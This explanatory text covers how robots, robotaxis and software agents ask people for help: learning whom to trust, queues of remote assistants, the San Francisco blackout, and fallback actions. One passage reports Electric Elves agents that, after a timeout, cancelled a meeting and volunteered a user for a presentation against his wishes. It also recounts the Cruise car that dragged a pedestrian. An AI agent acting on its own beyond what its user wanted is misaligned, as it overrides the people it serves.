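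A stop command also has no effect if the robot doesn't recognise it. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles after some had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* (Hogan) reports that one car tried to drive past a rolling police roadblock. The cars may have misread the signals, in which case a rule that put stop commands first would not have helped. Neither report suggests that the cars recognised the signals and overrode them.

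### Learning whom to trust

For factual answers, a robot can estimate each person's reliability from experience. Rosenthal and colleagues built an algorithm called LM-HOP to learn the availability (α) and accuracy (η) of the office workers in their planning model. It works as follows:

1. The robot starts with a guess at each person's α and η, and computes the best plan for those values.
2. It usually follows the plan but sometimes takes a random action, so that it also tries people whom the plan would ignore.
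3. After each request, it adjusts its estimates. An answer raises α and silence lowers it. An answer that agrees with the robot's own estimate of its location raises η, and one that disagrees lowers it.
4. If a statistical test shows with 95% confidence that somebody's record no longer fits the values behind the plan, the robot computes a new plan.

In a simulation with two helpers who were available 70% and 40% of the time, the algorithm started with an estimate of 0% for both. After 5,000 runs, its estimates were 67% and 41%. It recomputed its plan only 20 to 30 times, whereas earlier methods needed at least a thousand recalculations on problems of similar size.

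Learning had a price, though. The table gives the average reward per run for four strategies:

| Strategy | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Always explore | −0.2 |
| LM-HOP | 3.0 |
| Always follow the current best plan | 4.7 |
| Know the true values from the start | 5.6 |

LM-HOP earned less than the strategy that never explored, but Rosenthal and colleagues still preferred it because the other strategy earned very little when it happened to start with the less available helper. The estimates took 1,000 to 2,000 runs to settle. At one run per working day, that would take four to eight years, and many of the helpers would have changed offices by then.

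LM-HOP can also lower its estimate for the wrong person when nobody answers. A robot that asks where it is can't be certain whom it is asking, so the algorithm lowers its estimate of α for everyone the robot might have been addressing. Suppose that, at the tenth step, the robot gives a 60% probability to being outside office A and 40% to being outside office B. It is really outside B, whose occupant is away. If its estimates of α were 90% for A and 10% for B, they fall to 84.6% and 9.6%. The estimate drops much more for the reliable person in office A, who never heard the request, than for the absent person in office B.

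The rule for accuracy has a similar weakness, because the robot can check answers only against its own estimate of its location. If it has high confidence in a wrong estimate, it lowers the score of a person who answered correctly. Rosenthal and colleagues acknowledged that the estimates might not converge to the true values. A robot could avoid much of the problem by scoring people only after it has confirmed its location another way, such as with a ceiling marker.

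### Second opinions

A robot can also check an answer by asking somebody else. How much confirmation it needs depends on what it will do with the answer. Suppose a car estimates a 50% probability that a school bus is loading, and a helper who is right 90% of the time says it isn't. The probability falls to 10%. The car can keep waiting without any confirmation, but if passing a loading bus is 100 times as bad as waiting needlessly, it should pass only when the probability is below about 1%. A second "No" from an equally accurate and independent helper lowers the probability to 1.2%, so the car needs a third "No", which lowers it to 0.14%.

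This calculation assumes that helpers make mistakes independently, which is unlikely if they all look at the same picture. The next table compares independent helpers with helpers who are all misled by something such as glare in 5% of scenes. Each helper is right 90% of the time in both columns.

| How often the answer is right | Independent errors | Shared problem in 5% of scenes |
|---|---|---|
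| One helper | 90% | 90% |
| Two helpers, when they agree | 98.8% | 94.2% |
| Majority of three helpers | 97.2% | 94.2% |
| Majority of a very large number | Almost 100% | 95% |

With the shared problem, adding helpers can't raise accuracy above 95%. Their agreement may even do harm by making a wrong answer look well supported. A second helper adds more if they have a different view of the scene and haven't heard the first answer. A bystander beside the bus might see a stop arm that the car's camera missed, whereas another remote assistant in the same room would have the same image and training as the first.

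Other people's behaviour is an especially poor check on an answer, because people copy one another. In Austin, a car that watched other drivers to decide whether to pass the bus would have seen many of them pass it.

Each extra opinion takes up another person's time and delays the robot, so it makes most sense to seek one only when an answer would permit a dangerous or irreversible action.

### Would a robotaxi reject dangerous advice?

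According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, all seven companies in its inquiry assured it that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice from remote assistants. In their published letters, some companies promise more than others. Aurora (2026), which makes driverless trucks, wrote that its system acts on a suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so. The table summarises all seven letters.

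| Company | What its letter promises |
|---|---|
| Aurora | The truck will not accept a recommendation that is unsafe to follow |
| May Mobility | The vehicle must validate every suggestion, and can reject, adjust or delay it |
| Motional | The vehicle will not carry out a manoeuvre if it detects a risk, such as an object in its path |
| Nuro | The vehicle overrides advice that could create a safety risk |
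| Tesla | The car accepts remote commands only within limits on speed, connection quality and so on |
| Waymo | The car refuses unsafe paths and can reject other suggestions |
| Zoox | The car will not act on guidance that conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk |

In its letter, Tesla describes limits on how a remote operator can move the car, but it doesn't plainly promise that the car will reject bad advice. The company may have made that promise in its later correspondence with the senator's office.

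Several of the companies' promises are about manoeuvres. A car can check a suggested path with its own sensors and refuse to drive into a cyclist. In Austin, however, the assistant gave the car false information, not an unsafe path. The danger was that a child might step out, but the car passed the bus without a collision, so a check for obstacles could have found nothing wrong. The senator's office wrote that the case casts doubt on the companies' assurances. The case refutes the idea that a car will always catch dangerous advice, but it is compatible with Waymo's narrower statement that its cars refuse unsafe paths.

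Zoox's promise is broader, since guidance that "conflicts with reality" would include false facts. But a car can detect the conflict only if its own sensors can answer the question, and it often asks for help because they can't. The car's software and the person helping it may also be prone to errors in the same situations. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), Waymo's December 2025 recall concerned a defect that could make its cars pass school buses after slowing or stopping. A car with that defect would be unlikely to catch an assistant's mistake about a school bus. Regulators are still reviewing whether the remedy was adequate.

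The companies have published little evidence of how well the safeguards work. Motional's letter reports no crash or near miss to which remote assistance contributed. Waymo wrote that it tests every software release to check that vehicles refuse unsafe paths, but it gave no results and withheld its records of incidents involving remote assistance as confidential. None of the seven letters states how many times a vehicle rejected advice or how often it was right to do so.

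Koopman (2026) argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that the question is whether the robotaxi and its remote assistant are acceptably safe together. One way to test this would be to give cars deliberately wrong answers in simulation and count how many they reject, counting unsafe paths and false facts separately. A car that ignored all advice would get a perfect score, so the test would also have to include correct answers, especially correct instructions to stay put.

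## Waiting for a busy supervisor

A correct answer can still come too late. An office worker's availability (α) depends on meetings and habits, but the availability of a supervisor of many robots depends mainly on the robots, because one request may time out while the supervisor handles another. Companies share supervisors anyway, since a robot that needs its own full-time supervisor saves little work.

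### How many robots one person can serve

Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derived it from two quantities:

- Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot works acceptably after a person stops attending to it.
- Interaction time (IT) is how long the person then needs to get it working acceptably again. Olsen and Goodrich preferred to speak of interaction effort, because most of it is thinking, which is hard to time.

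Each robot takes up IT / (IT + NT) of the person's attention. Fan-out is the inverse of that share:

fan-out = (IT + NT) / IT

If a robot runs for nine minutes (its neglect time) and then needs one minute of help (its interaction time), it takes a tenth of a person's attention, so one person can serve ten robots (the fan-out). Doubling the neglect time to 18 minutes raises the fan-out to 19, and so does halving the interaction time to 30 seconds.

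However, the two quantities are not independent. A robot that took instructions in formal logic might run for a long time unattended, but writing the instructions could take more time than the robot saved. A slower robot also has a longer neglect time, because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle, but it gets less done.

Interaction time depends heavily on what the robot asks the person to do. In *Introducing ROADS*, Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) had 23 people guide simulated self-driving vehicles through road works. Between one and four vehicles asked for help at once, and participants had 120 seconds to get them all through. Without zooming out, they needed at least ten inputs per vehicle to draw its path with the mouse, seven to place points along the path, or three to choose among paths suggested by the software. Four vehicles therefore required at least 40, 28 or 12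 inputs. Participants resolved the fewest requests when they drew paths, and they preferred choosing from the software's suggestions. Colley and colleagues concluded that one person could handle several requests at once, but with poorer performance. They stopped at four vehicles because pilot tests had shown that number to be highly demanding.

Interaction time also tends to grow with the number of robots. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood divided it into four parts: checking all the robots and choosing one, recalling what that robot was doing, working out a solution, and giving the command. With more robots, the supervisor has more to check and more situations to recall. A fan-out calculated from one person helping one robot will therefore be too high.

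Neglect time was also hard to measure. Olsen and Wood first gave simulated robots random goals and timed how long they kept making progress. This overestimated how long people would leave the robots alone. Users stepped in early when they saw a robot heading for a dead end, and they set short goals because they didn't trust it with long ones. Olsen and Wood then switched to activity time, which runs from one command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command. A robot that reliably asks for help spares the supervisor some checking and might also make users less likely to step in early.

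### The waits that fan-out leaves out

The basic formula assumes that a robot gets attention as soon as it needs it. With ten robots that each need one minute in every ten, this works only if they take turns perfectly. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, studied what happens when they don't. Twelve people each supervised four simulated military drones in two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required a new plan and one with thirteen. A drone could wait for three reasons:

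| Reason for the wait | Average |
|---|---|
| The operator was working on this drone's problem | 81.5 seconds |
| The operator was busy with another drone | 35.0 seconds |
| The operator had not realised that the drone needed attention | 263.7 seconds |

Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of all waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. In a typical case, the operator forgot about a drone circling over its target.

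The revised formula counts the time spent solving a problem as interaction time and adds the other waits (WT):

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

In the earlier example, an average wait of two minutes would reduce fan-out from 10 to 9 / (1 + 2) + 1 = 4. In the drone experiment, including the waits lowered predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on how the software supported the operator. The 36% reduction came with the most automated version, in which drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

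More advice did not always help. One version predicted busy periods and recommended schedule changes to relieve them, but operators became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they overlooked drones with problems, and long queues formed. Only three people used each version, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The formula is also rough, because it treats a minute of a robot's waiting as equal to a minute of a person's work. Cummings and Mitchell offered it as an upper limit on capacity, not a forecast.

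Help requests should shorten the largest of these waits, since the robot announces its own problem. Lewis, Chien and colleagues, in *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control*, tested this with thirty people who used six robots to search a simulated building for victims. Some of the robots got stuck. Without alarms, the delays before participants selected the failed robots totaled 1,210 seconds in a 15-minute session. A panel that showed every failure cut this by 23%, to 933 seconds. Much of the delay remained because participants were also busy with their main task, looking for victims.

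### When requests form a queue

Remote assistants usually work as a team, with each new request going to whoever is free. Suppose that ten assistants take 30 seconds per request on average. Together they can clear 20 requests a minute. If requests arrive at random and the time to answer them also varies randomly, queueing theory gives these results:

| Requests per minute | Share of assistants' time in use | Requests that have to wait | Mean wait |
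|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 80% | 41% | 6 seconds |
| 19 | 95% | 83% | 50 seconds |
| 25 | 100% | Eventually all | Grows without limit |

When the team can keep up, the mean wait is

probability of having to wait / (requests the team can clear per minute − requests arriving per minute)

At 16 requests a minute, the wait is 0.41 / 4, or about 0.1 minutes. At 19, it is 0.83 / 1, or about 0.8 minutes. Requests increase by less than a fifth, but the wait becomes eight times as long. The assistants still have idle moments at 19 requests a minute, but they can't use them to answer requests that haven't arrived yet.

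At 25 requests a minute, five more arrive each minute than the team can clear. After an hour, about 300 are waiting, and a new request has to wait 15 minutes. If the rate then falls back to 16 a minute, the backlog shrinks by only four requests a minute and takes another 75 minutes to clear.

Slower answers have the same effect as extra requests. If a confusing situation raises the average answering time from 30 seconds to 40, the team can clear only 15 requests a minute, and the queue grows even at the normal load of 16.

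The calculation also assumes that assistants work equally well however busy they are. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo found evidence in a simulation that operators who share robots may be more effective when they work below full capacity. A company that judges its staffing by how little time its assistants spend idle therefore risks longer waits and worse answers.

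Sharing a queue shortens waits. If each of the ten assistants had their own group of robots and received 1.6 requests a minute, the mean wait would be two minutes instead of six seconds, because one assistant would often have a queue while a colleague had nothing to do. Larger teams shorten waits further. Twenty assistants who share 32 requests a minute are just as busy as ten who share 16, but the mean wait is about two seconds.

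This advantage depends on robots needing help at different times for unrelated reasons. A locked gate that stops one delivery robot doesn't affect whether a parked van blocks another in the next street. If robots make an average of 16 independent requests a minute, the actual number will be between 12 and 20 in about three minutes out of four, because busy robots and quiet ones largely balance out.

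Robots' requests don't balance out when one event affects all the robots. If a storm, a software fault or a power cut makes 300 robots ask for help within a minute, the ten assistants need 15 minutes to answer them, even if each robot normally asks only once a day. Adding robots from the same area makes the surge bigger instead of smoothing demand. Pooling still helps if the assistants also serve distant, unaffected cities, because they can switch to helping the affected one, but requests from the other cities then wait too.

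A company could hire enough people to handle the busiest minute, but nearly all of them would be idle on an ordinary day. It would need 150 assistants to answer 300 requests within one minute at 30 seconds each, and only eight to handle the normal load of 16 a minute.

### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. In a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its robotaxis were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

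Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Sometimes a car also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe and appropriate to go, and waits for an answer. The first lights failed as early as noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable difficulty. At about 3 p.m., the company began calling some vehicles back because its own premises had lost power. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose well above their usual level, and answers took longer. Some cars stood at dark junctions and added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m., the company suspended its service and tried to park its cars or return them to their depots. It resumed service the next day, except where the power was still out.

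During those eleven hours, the fleet had 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of them, the car eventually drove on by itself. Staff or others retrieved the rest.

The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) gives a harsher account. It says at least three Waymo vehicles got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. In its filing, Waymo mentioned only two cases in which emergency workers had to move its cars and declined to speculate about the workers' other experiences.

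It isn't clear how much of this harm came from the queue for remote assistance. SFCTA does not specify whether any of the three vehicles was waiting for an answer. The obstruction at the substation fire may have had another cause, because that fire caused the blackout and the surge in requests came about five hours after the first lights failed. But according to SFCTA, the company told a city hearing on 2 March 2026 that the surge had also slowed its answers on the telephone line for emergency workers. In one case, a response took almost an hour. Emergency workers therefore had more trouble reaching the people who could have helped to clear a stopped car, at a time when more cars had stopped.

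SFCTA also describes "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" as stalled, which appears to confuse stops with vehicles. Only 829 vehicles were in the area, so the 1,593 stops average almost two per vehicle. As Waymo points out, the total includes stops for heavy traffic, other drivers' behaviour and stationary vehicles ahead, as well as for dark traffic lights. A car that stands in a lane for two minutes can hold up others whatever made it stop, so Waymo goes too far in arguing that these other causes make the number no measure of its effect on traffic. Without a breakdown by cause and location, nobody outside the company can work out how many of the stops came from slow answers.

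Waymo's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world*, written within days of the blackout, reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. If all of these crossings took place in the six hours before Waymo suspended service, they averaged about 20 a minute. Even if every crossing had required a 30-second answer, ten assistants could roughly have kept pace with that average, so the average alone doesn't explain the backlog. Requests may have come in bunches, answers may have taken much longer on chaotic streets, or too few assistants may have been free. Waymo has not published the number of requests, the waiting times or how many assistants were on duty that evening.

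In February 2026, Waymo reported having about 70 assistants worldwide for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43 vehicles. The assistants answer requests as they come in rather than watching the vehicles continuously. If all the vehicles were on the road and shared this help equally, each would get at most 84 seconds of an assistant's time per hour. This staffing can be enough on an ordinary day but far too low when vehicles across a whole district need help. At the March hearing, company representatives declined to disclose the ratio of remote operators to vehicles or when the company would increase its capacity.

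Most of the remedies Waymo announced aim to reduce or detect surges in requests rather than add assistants. According to the blog post, the company had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its service was young and was now adapting them to a larger fleet. By the time of its filing, Waymo had set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. It could also mark an area as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context so they send fewer requests. At the hearing, Waymo said it had also created a system for prioritizing operational problems and given emergency-line staff more training.

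Asking less often is sensible if the cars could have handled nearly all the junctions anyway, as the 7,000 crossings suggest. But it also removes a human check in places where a mistake could cause a collision. The company hasn't reported how often assistants told a car at a dark junction not to go, a figure that would show how useful that check was. The blackout setting also covers only power cuts, and an earthquake or a flood could make the whole fleet ask about something else. An alert for any unusual rise in requests would still give some warning.

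In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggested another possible cause. He observed that some of the robotaxis were blocking one another, and speculated that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could create spiralling delays, worse than a shortage of assistants alone would cause. If an assistant tells the third car in a line to go while the first is still waiting, the third cannot move and may soon ask again. A different fallback action, such as pulling over before the junction, would have kept more lanes clear, but it would not have shortened the queue of requests.

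### Which request to answer first

Answering requests in order of arrival seems fair but can lengthen the average wait. Suppose three robots ask almost at once and need 60, 10 and 20 seconds of help. In that order, they wait 0, 60 and 70 seconds, an average of about 43. Taking the shortest job first makes the waits 0, 10 and 30 seconds, an average of about 13. But a robot with a long problem may then wait indefinitely if short requests keep arriving.

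People don't always benefit when software imposes the best order for fixing robot failures. In another experiment by Lewis and colleagues, thirty people searched for victims with eight simulated robots, whose failures took different amounts of time to fix. Participants either saw all the failures and chose which to fix, or saw one at a time in an order set by the software.

| Average per session | All failures shown | Shortest first | Order of arrival |
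|---|---|---|---|
| Failures resolved | 17.8 | 17.0 | 15.7 |
| Victims that appeared on camera but went unmarked | 15 | 13 | 11 |
| Victims marked wrongly | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

People who chose for themselves fixed the most robots but overlooked the most victims and were more frustrated. Queueing theory predicts that taking the shortest job first will clear the most requests, but this order gave no advantage over free choice. Lewis and colleagues suggest that one reason is the time people lose when software moves them to a robot they weren't thinking about. Participants could also see all the options at a glance with only eight robots, which would be much harder with 800.

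Larger fleets need some automatic ranking. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022), an early method for robots that learn from their supervisors, gives every robot a priority score and sends each free supervisor to the unassisted robot with the highest score. A robot with a score of zero gets no help even if a supervisor is free. Supervisors must stay with a robot for a minimum time so that they don't switch back and forth.

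The best-performing version prioritized stuck robots, then robots unsure what to do, then robots likely to get into trouble. At the start of training, however, it left stuck robots waiting because supervisors' time was better spent teaching. A robot that still performed badly would soon have got stuck again.

Hoque and colleagues tested the method on 100 simulated robots with ten simulated supervisors. Its return on human effort, which is the fleet's performance divided by the human time used, was up to 8.8 times that of other methods. With four real robot arms and two people, the advantage was small. One reason may be that people sometimes chose arbitrarily between equally good actions. The robots then became uncertain which to copy and asked for help when any choice would have been fine.

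The method assumes that all supervisors act alike, understand each robot's situation perfectly, and can switch between robots without delay. *IIFL* (2023) drops the assumption that supervisors act alike. Both methods treat the robots as independent, but the cars at San Francisco's dark junctions were not. A car at the head of a line should get a higher priority than its own uncertainty would give it, because moving it also frees the cars behind.

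A recent result shows why scoring each request separately can fail even when nothing blocks anything else. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, studied software agents that share one person. Each agent lacks a piece of information, which it can look for in old records or ask the person to supply. In their example, the person can answer one question at a time, and the tasks differ as follows:

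- Task A costs 4 points for each period of delay, and its agent has a 75% chance of finding the answer itself.
- Task B costs 1 point per period, and its agent has a 10% chance.
- Task C costs 0.5 points per period, and only the person can supply the answer.

The table gives the lowest expected total cost after each choice of first question:

| Unfinished tasks | Answer A first | Answer B first |
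|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 |

When only A and B are waiting, the person should answer A first, which is more urgent. When C joins the queue, B should go first, although nothing about A or B has changed. Answering A first would probably leave both B and C waiting. If the person answers B while A's agent searches, there is a 75% chance that A will need no answer, and the person can then turn to C. No score based on each task alone can produce both decisions.

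Finding the exact best order becomes impractical as the number of tasks grows, so Wang and colleagues estimate how much the tasks in each pair delay each other. Suppose the person is available half the time and two agents can do nothing until they get an answer. If each period of delay adds a penalty of 4 points for one agent and 1 point for the other, the less urgent agent goes second and waits two extra periods on average, which adds 2 points to the total. The system adds up these penalties for all pairs and chooses the action with the lowest estimated total. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its average penalty was within 0.07% of the best possible and 18% to 31% lower than with three common rules for deciding when to ask.

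Agents in this model can also withdraw a question if they find the answer first, much as Waymo's cars keep working on a problem while they wait. This option can increase the person's work, because an agent that can withdraw its question has less reason to search before asking. In one example, the option lowered the total cost from 3.60 to 3.55 but raised the probability that the person had to answer from 50% to 75%. The model assumes that answers are always correct and that the system knows each agent's chance of finding the information, so it keeps part of the perfect-helper assumption.

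Ranking only reorders an existing queue, but a company can also avoid sending robots on tasks that will need help when nobody is free to give it. Siwek and Świetlicka (2026) simulated this in *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help*, using 33,079 recorded transport requests from a German hospital. For each item, software chose between a human porter and one of two robots. Every robot trip also needed people to load the robot, receive the item and sometimes clean up afterwards.

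One version of the software forecast how busy the porters would be and tried to minimise late deliveries, counting each urgent one four times. When robots relied on porters for at least some of their help, this version started 46% of robot trips when no porter was idle, compared with 18% for a system that used robots equally often but chose the trips at random. The software sent robots when the queue for porters was long, which was also when the robots would have to wait longest for help.

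Siwek and Świetlicka then added a simple condition: send a robot only if somebody appears to be free at both ends of the trip.

| | Forecast only | With the added condition |
|---|---|---|
| Robots' calls to staff per day | 6.5 | 3.6 |
| Time robots spent waiting for people per day | 36 minutes | 15.5 minutes |
| Average lateness per delivery (weighted by urgency) | 1.08 minutes | 0.99 minutes |
| Staff time saved per day | 11.9 minutes | 6.5 minutes |

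Deliveries became more punctual mostly because the software used the robots less. Using only porters was better still, with an average lateness of 0.97 minutes. These results come from one hospital's records and assumed times for tasks such as loading and cleaning. Robots that needed less help per trip could do better. The robots' disadvantage grew in further simulations with fewer porters, which is when a hospital might most want robots. Cutting the porters' daily shifts from 62 to 44 more than doubled the extra lateness that the robots caused, because the robots needed help from the same overstretched people.

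## What a robot does when no one answers

The cars that waited for confirmation during the San Francisco blackout were in a queue, where requests usually get an answer eventually. Some requests never get one, so a robot needs a fallback action to take when no usable answer arrives. The best fallback depends partly on why nobody has replied, and the robot often can't tell.

### Reasons for silence

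A request can go unanswered for several reasons:

- Nobody has the job of answering. A delivery robot may get stuck at 3 a.m., after its support desk has closed.
- Nobody is nearby. CoBot may arrive at a lift that no one else wants to use.
- The connection has failed, so the request never reaches a remote assistant or the reply never reaches the robot.
- Somebody is there but doesn't respond. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) tells of a passenger who was riding home late from a birthday party. The next thing he knew, Los Angeles firefighters were opening the door and asking if he was OK.

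These cases call for different responses. Waiting may help at the lift, where someone could walk past at any moment, but no one will answer at a closed support desk until morning. A robot with a broken connection might do better to ask a bystander. If a car's passenger doesn't respond, they may be asleep, or they may be seriously ill and need an ambulance.

Even people with time to investigate can be wrong about why a robot stopped. In August 2023, Cruise's driverless cars stalled in San Francisco's North Beach and blocked traffic. A Cruise manager said that a music festival about four miles away had overloaded the mobile network, so remote advisers had trouble routing the cars, according to The Truth About Cars' *San Francisco Traffic Stands Still After Cruise AVs Stall in North Beach*. Within days, the company instead blamed pedestrians who had deliberately interfered with the cars, according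 to KTVU's *Outside Lands not to blame* (2023).

A robot can use the length of a silence to estimate whether a reply is still coming. Suppose it estimates an 80% chance that a helper has received its request. A helper who has received it replies after one minute on average, and the chance of a reply in the next moment stays the same however long the robot has waited. In the other 20% of cases, no reply will come. After one minute of silence, the chance that a reply is still coming has fallen to 60%. After three minutes it is 17%, and after five it is 3%.

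### Choosing a fallback action

No fallback action is safe everywhere. The table gives the conditions under which each is reasonably safe.

| Fallback action | When it is safe | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | The robot is out of the way and delay does no harm | CoBot stands beside a lift with a parcel that nobody needs urgently |
| Stop safely | The robot can reach a place where standing still endangers nobody | A delivery robot moves to the edge of a wide pavement |
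| Act on its own best guess | A mistake would be cheap and easy to undo | A robot that is unsure which of two rooms it wants tries the nearer one |
| Look for another helper | The robot can leave without creating a danger, and the next person is able to help | CoBot drives from the lift to an office |
| Abandon the task | Nobody will suffer if it stays undone, and the robot tells the people who were relying on it | A hospital robot returns routine supplies to the storeroom and notifies the ward |

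A robot can also try several of these in turn, but the timing is hard to get right. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes Electric Elves, a team of software agents that arranged meetings for a research group at the University of Southern California. Each researcher had an agent that could ask them whether they would be on time for a meeting. In an early version, an agent that asked would wait indefinitely for an answer while the other participants wasted time in the meeting room.

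The designers then set a five-minute limit, after which the agent decided for itself. This led one agent to cancel the group's weekly research meeting by mistake. Another volunteered its user for a presentation that he did not want to give. A third postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

Scerri and colleagues replaced the fixed limit with a plan that the agent calculates in advance. It might ask the user, postpone the meeting to buy time, ask again and finally decide alone. The calculation uses the quality of each party's decision, the probability of a reply at each moment, the cost of delay, and the cost and benefit of postponing. For the simplest plan, which is to ask and then act alone, their formula implies that another minute's wait is worthwhile if

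chance of a reply in that minute × (value of the person's decision − value of the agent's own) > cost of that minute's delay

Suppose there is a 20% chance of a reply in the next minute, the user's decision is worth 10 points and the agent's guess is worth 4. Waiting that minute then gains 0.2 × (10 − 4) = 1.2 points on average. That justifies waiting before the meeting, when a minute's delay might lose half a point, but not once people are in the room and each minute loses 3 points. If the agent's best guess is to cancel the meeting, and a wrong cancellation would be so disruptive that the guess is worth −30 on average, waiting gains 0.2 × (10 − (−30)) = 8 points. The agent should then keep waiting, or postpone the meeting, even with people in the room, so a single five-minute limit can't suit both cases.

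The new agents ran around the clock for several months and made thousands of these decisions, which Scerri and colleagues judged consistently sensible. Users could also forbid particular actions. A similar ban could prevent a robot from ever treating silence as permission to do something irreversible.

### How CoBot looks for another helper

Rosenthal and Veloso worked out a fallback plan for a robot that can go and find people. When CoBot needs someone to operate the lift, it follows these steps:

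1. It drives to the lift, asks for help there and waits up to a time limit.
2. If nobody helps, it estimates the cost of trying each office and drives to the cheapest.
3. It asks there and waits for a reply.
4. If the person agrees, they go to the lift together. If that fails, or nobody agrees, CoBot crosses the office off its list and works out the next cheapest from where it now is.
5. It stops when somebody has helped or the list is empty, in which case it reports failure.

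The time limit at the lift was hard to set. Rosenthal and Veloso first used queueing theory, assuming that people arrive at random at a steady average rate, and found that the robot would never leave. Under that assumption, a robot that has waited ten minutes can expect the same further wait as one that has just arrived, so if waiting was worthwhile at the start, it always will be.

They turned instead to the "rent or buy" problem. A skier who doesn't know how long the season will last can rent skis until the rent adds up to the purchase price, and then buy. The skier then never spends more than twice what they would have spent if they had known the season's length. For CoBot, waiting is like renting, and fetching somebody from an office is like buying. If fetching a helper takes about three minutes, CoBot waits three minutes before going, so getting help should take no more than about six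 minutes. In simulations, a robot that went straight to the offices almost always found help in under three minutes, while one that only waited at the lift took five or ten minutes on average, depending on the floor. CoBot's method fell in between.

The expected cost of going to an office for help combines the effort of the trip with the risk that it fails or is unnecessary. The next table gives an example with two offices and invented values. Both occupants are in and know how to use a lift.

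| | Near office, busy occupant | Far office, free occupant |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's journey | 1 | 3 |
| Interruption | 4 | 2 |
| Chance that the person agrees | 30% | 90% |
| Helper's walk | 1 | 3 |
| Risk of a needless trip (20% chance of a cost of 5) | 1 | 1 |
| Having to try elsewhere | 20 | 20 |
| Expected cost | 19.6 | 10.6 |

For the near office, the sum is 1 + 4 + 0.3 × (1 + 1) + 0.7 × 20 = 19.6. The robot should drive past it to the far one, because a refusal would add more to the sum than the longer journey. In the real building, CoBot used sensors in the offices to detect who was in, so it mainly had to estimate who was free.

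The cost of having to try another office is the hardest to calculate, because its exact value is the expected cost of the best remaining office, which depends on the best one after that, and so on. The simulated floor had 28 offices, which the robot could visit in about 3 × 10²⁹ different orders. CoBot therefore uses a fixed number, set higher than the cost of getting help from any office.

The method doesn't limit how many people the robot disturbs. The robot could visit all 28 offices before giving up, and each refusal would add to a disruption that would outweigh the benefit of delivering the parcel. Capping the number of visits would be a simple remedy. The method also relies on the robot being able to wait at a lift, or leave it, without endangering anyone.

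### When pulling over does harm

A driverless car in traffic has no such freedom. Its usual fallback is to reach a minimal risk condition. SAE J3016, the engineering document that defines the levels of driving automation, uses this term for a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that, despite the name, the risk does not have to be the lowest possible.

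Several robotaxi companies told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that their cars are often designed to reach this condition, typically by pulling off to the side, if they can't contact a remote assistant in time. The senator's office objected that this design assumes the car can pull over safely without advice. The assumption is weakest when the car has misunderstood its surroundings, as happened in San Francisco on the night of 2 October 2023.

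A pedestrian was crossing a street against the signal when a human driver hit her and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi had no one on board. Koopman reconstructed what followed from the reports that Cruise had commissioned:

| Seconds after the robotaxi hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The car is travelling at 18.6 mph. Its software registers a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
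| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, with the woman underneath |
| Within 5 | Remote assistants connect while the car is still moving |
| 5.8 | The car detects that a wheel is slipping and begins to slow down |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

The car dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph, and she was critically injured. According to Cruise, the software misclassified a frontal collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. A map error contributed, because the car did not detect that it was already in the outermost lane. The car might have continued for up to 100 feet if her trapped body had not made the wheel slip.

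The Cruise car set off a twentieth of a second after stopping, before anyone could have advised it, so nobody had ignored a help request. Within five seconds of the impact, the remote assistants had sound and slightly delayed video from which they could tell that the car had hit someone. If the car had waited a few seconds, one of them could probably have told it to stay where it was. Koopman argues that a brief wait for remote assistance is justified after a collision, even if it blocks the road. He suggests that Cruise may have been under pressure to clear lanes quickly after earlier criticism of its stalled cars.

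Pausing leaves open what the car should do if the connection is down. After a collision, staying still is usually better, because moving safely requires knowing what is around and beneath the car. But a car that stays in a fast lane on a motorway may cause a second crash. Under Koopman's condition, the car should know where every vulnerable road user is, including anyone underneath, before it moves at all. A car that can't establish this would have to stay put and warn other traffic.

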